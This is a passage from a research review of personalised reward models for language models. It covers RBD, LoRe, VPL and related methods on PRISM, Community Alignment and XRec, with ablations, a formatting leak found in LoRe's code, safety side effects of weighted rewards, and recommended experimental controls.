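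RBD was applied to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by about 15,000 people in five countries. The Community Alignment experiment used 200 English-language users with a median of 225 comparisons each, far more than PRISM provides per user.

Neither dataset showed a reliable benefit from the personal terms. On Community Alignment, RBD's accuracy was 3.0 percentage points higher than the original reward model's 64.0%. Removing the personal terms changed RBD's accuracy by 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The whole improvement therefore came from learning what these users had in common. Comparing RBD only with the original reward model would have made the improvement look like an effect of personalisation.

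Users with at least 200 or 250 comparisons didn't benefit either, so a shortage of data per person isn't an obvious explanation. Too strong a penalty on the personal terms also isn't an obvious explanation, because removing the penalty made no difference.

The researchers also tried to adapt the model to 60 unseen users by fitting only δ. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the difference in percentage points, with the variation over three runs.

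| Comparisons from the new user | Shared part only | With fitted personal part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never helped, and with few comparisons it probably did some harm. The shared part alone beat the original reward model by 2.9 points on these new users.

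A result like this could also mean that RBD is bad at finding personal preferences, so the researchers tested it on data where they knew each user's preferences. They simulated 60 users with different preferences, who gave opposite answers on 37% of the distinct response pairs. In one run, a single shared direction predicted 52% of choices and a user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 points more accurate than another user's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, this difference was about zero.

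They then planted an artificial preference in PRISM's own embeddings, dividing users into two groups with opposite tastes. With 15 comparisons per user, test accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. RBD can therefore detect a strong division between users with about as much data as PRISM has.

But the planted preference was an easy case, with two opposed groups and a signal half as large as the typical difference between two responses. RBD could miss weaker tastes, or tastes that depend on the topic in a way that fixed directions can't represent. Even in the first simulation, it matched only about half of the users to their own direction. The researchers conclude that RBD couldn't recover useful individual preferences with this representation and these data, and they don't claim that people have none. VISTA's survey results suggest that people do differ, because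 its predictions became noticeably worse when it used another person's vector. Opinions on religion or politics may vary more than choices between two competent chatbot answers.

The finding also weakens the evidence for LoRe. When the researchers ran LoRe's published code, they found that it formatted chosen responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. Correcting the formatting lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, the same as the reward model it started from. Correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the error had affected accuracies in their paper. The effect on any one published result is unclear, since LoRe's reported accuracy on PRISM was 71.0%, far below 98%.

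The corrected LoRe also overfitted badly on Community Alignment. It predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the test choices, while RBD predicted 72.5% and 67%.

### Whether higher accuracy gives better outputs

Developers want a reward model that leads to responses people prefer, and pairwise accuracy measures this only indirectly. The pairs in a test set often differ in obvious ways, but a system that picks the best of many responses has to distinguish between candidates that are all fluent and relevant.

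VRF did best when Lee and colleagues used the reward models to choose among eight responses for PRISM users, which is some evidence that its higher accuracy leads to better choices. But GPT-5.1 judged the choices using a profile of each user's demographics, values and stated preferences, and the users never saw the responses. If GPT-5.1 relies on stereotypes about age or nationality, a reward model that reflects the same stereotypes will score well. The test also didn't compare these choices with ones based on another user's history, which would show whether VRF's advantage depended on the individual.

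*Rethinking Personalized Generation* includes that check. Its comparison of personalised reward models uses XRec, a dataset of explanations of why a product or place suits a particular person. For each case, a seven-billion-parameter language model wrote 64 explanations, and each method picked one. The score, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the user's own text appears, in the same order, in the chosen explanation.

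| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Preference Optimization | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| Small ranking model without preference labels | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |

Group Preference Optimization and VPL score highest among the methods that learn from a user's labelled examples, and both pass those examples through a trained network. At first sight, this suggests that inferring the user's representation works better than fitting it.

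Giving each trained method another user's parameters or examples changed its score by at most 0.0008. VPL's lead over LoRe is at least 14 times that on all three datasets. The differences between methods must therefore come almost entirely from how well each one learned to recognise a good explanation in general, so they are very weak evidence about which method learns more about individuals.

The set-up probably explains much of this. The language model had already read the user's profile when it wrote the 64 explanations, so all of them were personalised to some extent and the reward model had little left to add. Candidates written without the profile would have tested the reward models better. In each training pair, the explanation labelled "preferred" was the one whose wording was closer to something the user had written, rather than one chosen by the user.

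In the same study, general-purpose reward models did poorly at this kind of selection, even with the user's profile in their prompts. Across nine datasets, the best of four such models closed at most 23% of the gap between a single response and the best of 64. On the three datasets of long answers to questions, its pick was no better than a single sample. Training a reward model on pairs that people find easy to separate evidently doesn't prepare it to choose among 64 similar responses. But ROUGE-L rewards matching words, and a reader might well prefer an explanation phrased differently, so a study with human judges could give different results.

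### Side effects on safety

A gain in average accuracy can also hide harm. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong et al., 2025) compares several personalisation methods and examines both disagreement between users and the methods' side effects on safety.

When the reward is a weighted sum, personalisation could create a safety problem without any user asking for it. Suppose that a typical user has a weight of 1 on directness and 2 on caution. A harmful answer scores 1.5 higher than a refusal on directness and 1 lower on caution, so its reward is 0.5 lower. Another user keeps choosing direct answers to harmless questions, which raises their fitted weight on directness to 1.5. For this user, the harmful answer's reward is 0.25 higher than the refusal's, although none of their comparisons involved a harmful request.

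A developer wouldn't see this in ordinary preference accuracy, because few test comparisons contain harmful requests. They would have to check every personalised reward on a separate set of comparisons where the safe response should score higher for all users. Adding a hand-made safety component, as Barreto and colleagues suggest, helps only if the other weights can't grow large enough to outweigh it.

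### Controls for a convincing test

The most basic control is a shared reward model with the same network, training data and tuning as the personalised one. Setting the personal terms to zero, as RBD does, comes closest to this. But a model trained with personal terms may rely on them, so a separately trained shared model is a useful second baseline.

Swapping users' histories tests whether the vector contains anything specific to a person, but it can exaggerate the benefit of personalisation. In the running example of detailed and concise answers, accuracy is 90% with a user's own vector, 58% with a shared reward, and about 52% with the vector of another user picked at random, who often prefers the opposite style. The swap therefore lowers accuracy by 38 points, while the gain over a shared reward is only 32. On data such as PRISM, the swapped histories should also cover similar topics,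 or the result will again reflect differences in topic as well as taste.

| Control | What it rules out | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward trained on the same data | A gain from learning common preferences better | *Reward Basis Decomposition*, by removing the personal terms |
| Another user's history or vector | A vector that would suit anybody equally well | VISTA; *Rethinking Personalized Generation* |
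| Reversed or shuffled labels | A model that uses the questions but not the answers | Poddar and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| New questions in the user's history | Memorised answers to a fixed survey | PRISM tests, where people bring their own prompts |
| New users, including new kinds of user | Recognition of people or types from training | Lee and colleagues for new users; Barreto and colleagues for a left-out reward model |

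These controls must be combined, because a method can pass one and fail another. The lookup table described above would beat a shared reward and respond correctly to reversed labels, but fail on new questions. Testing on PRISM avoids fixed questions but introduces differences in topic. A stronger design would recruit several hundred people, have them all judge a common set of responses, and repeat some of the questions a few weeks later. Researchers could then estimate each person's consistency, leave some people out of training entirely, and fit the vectors on one set of prompts and test them on another.
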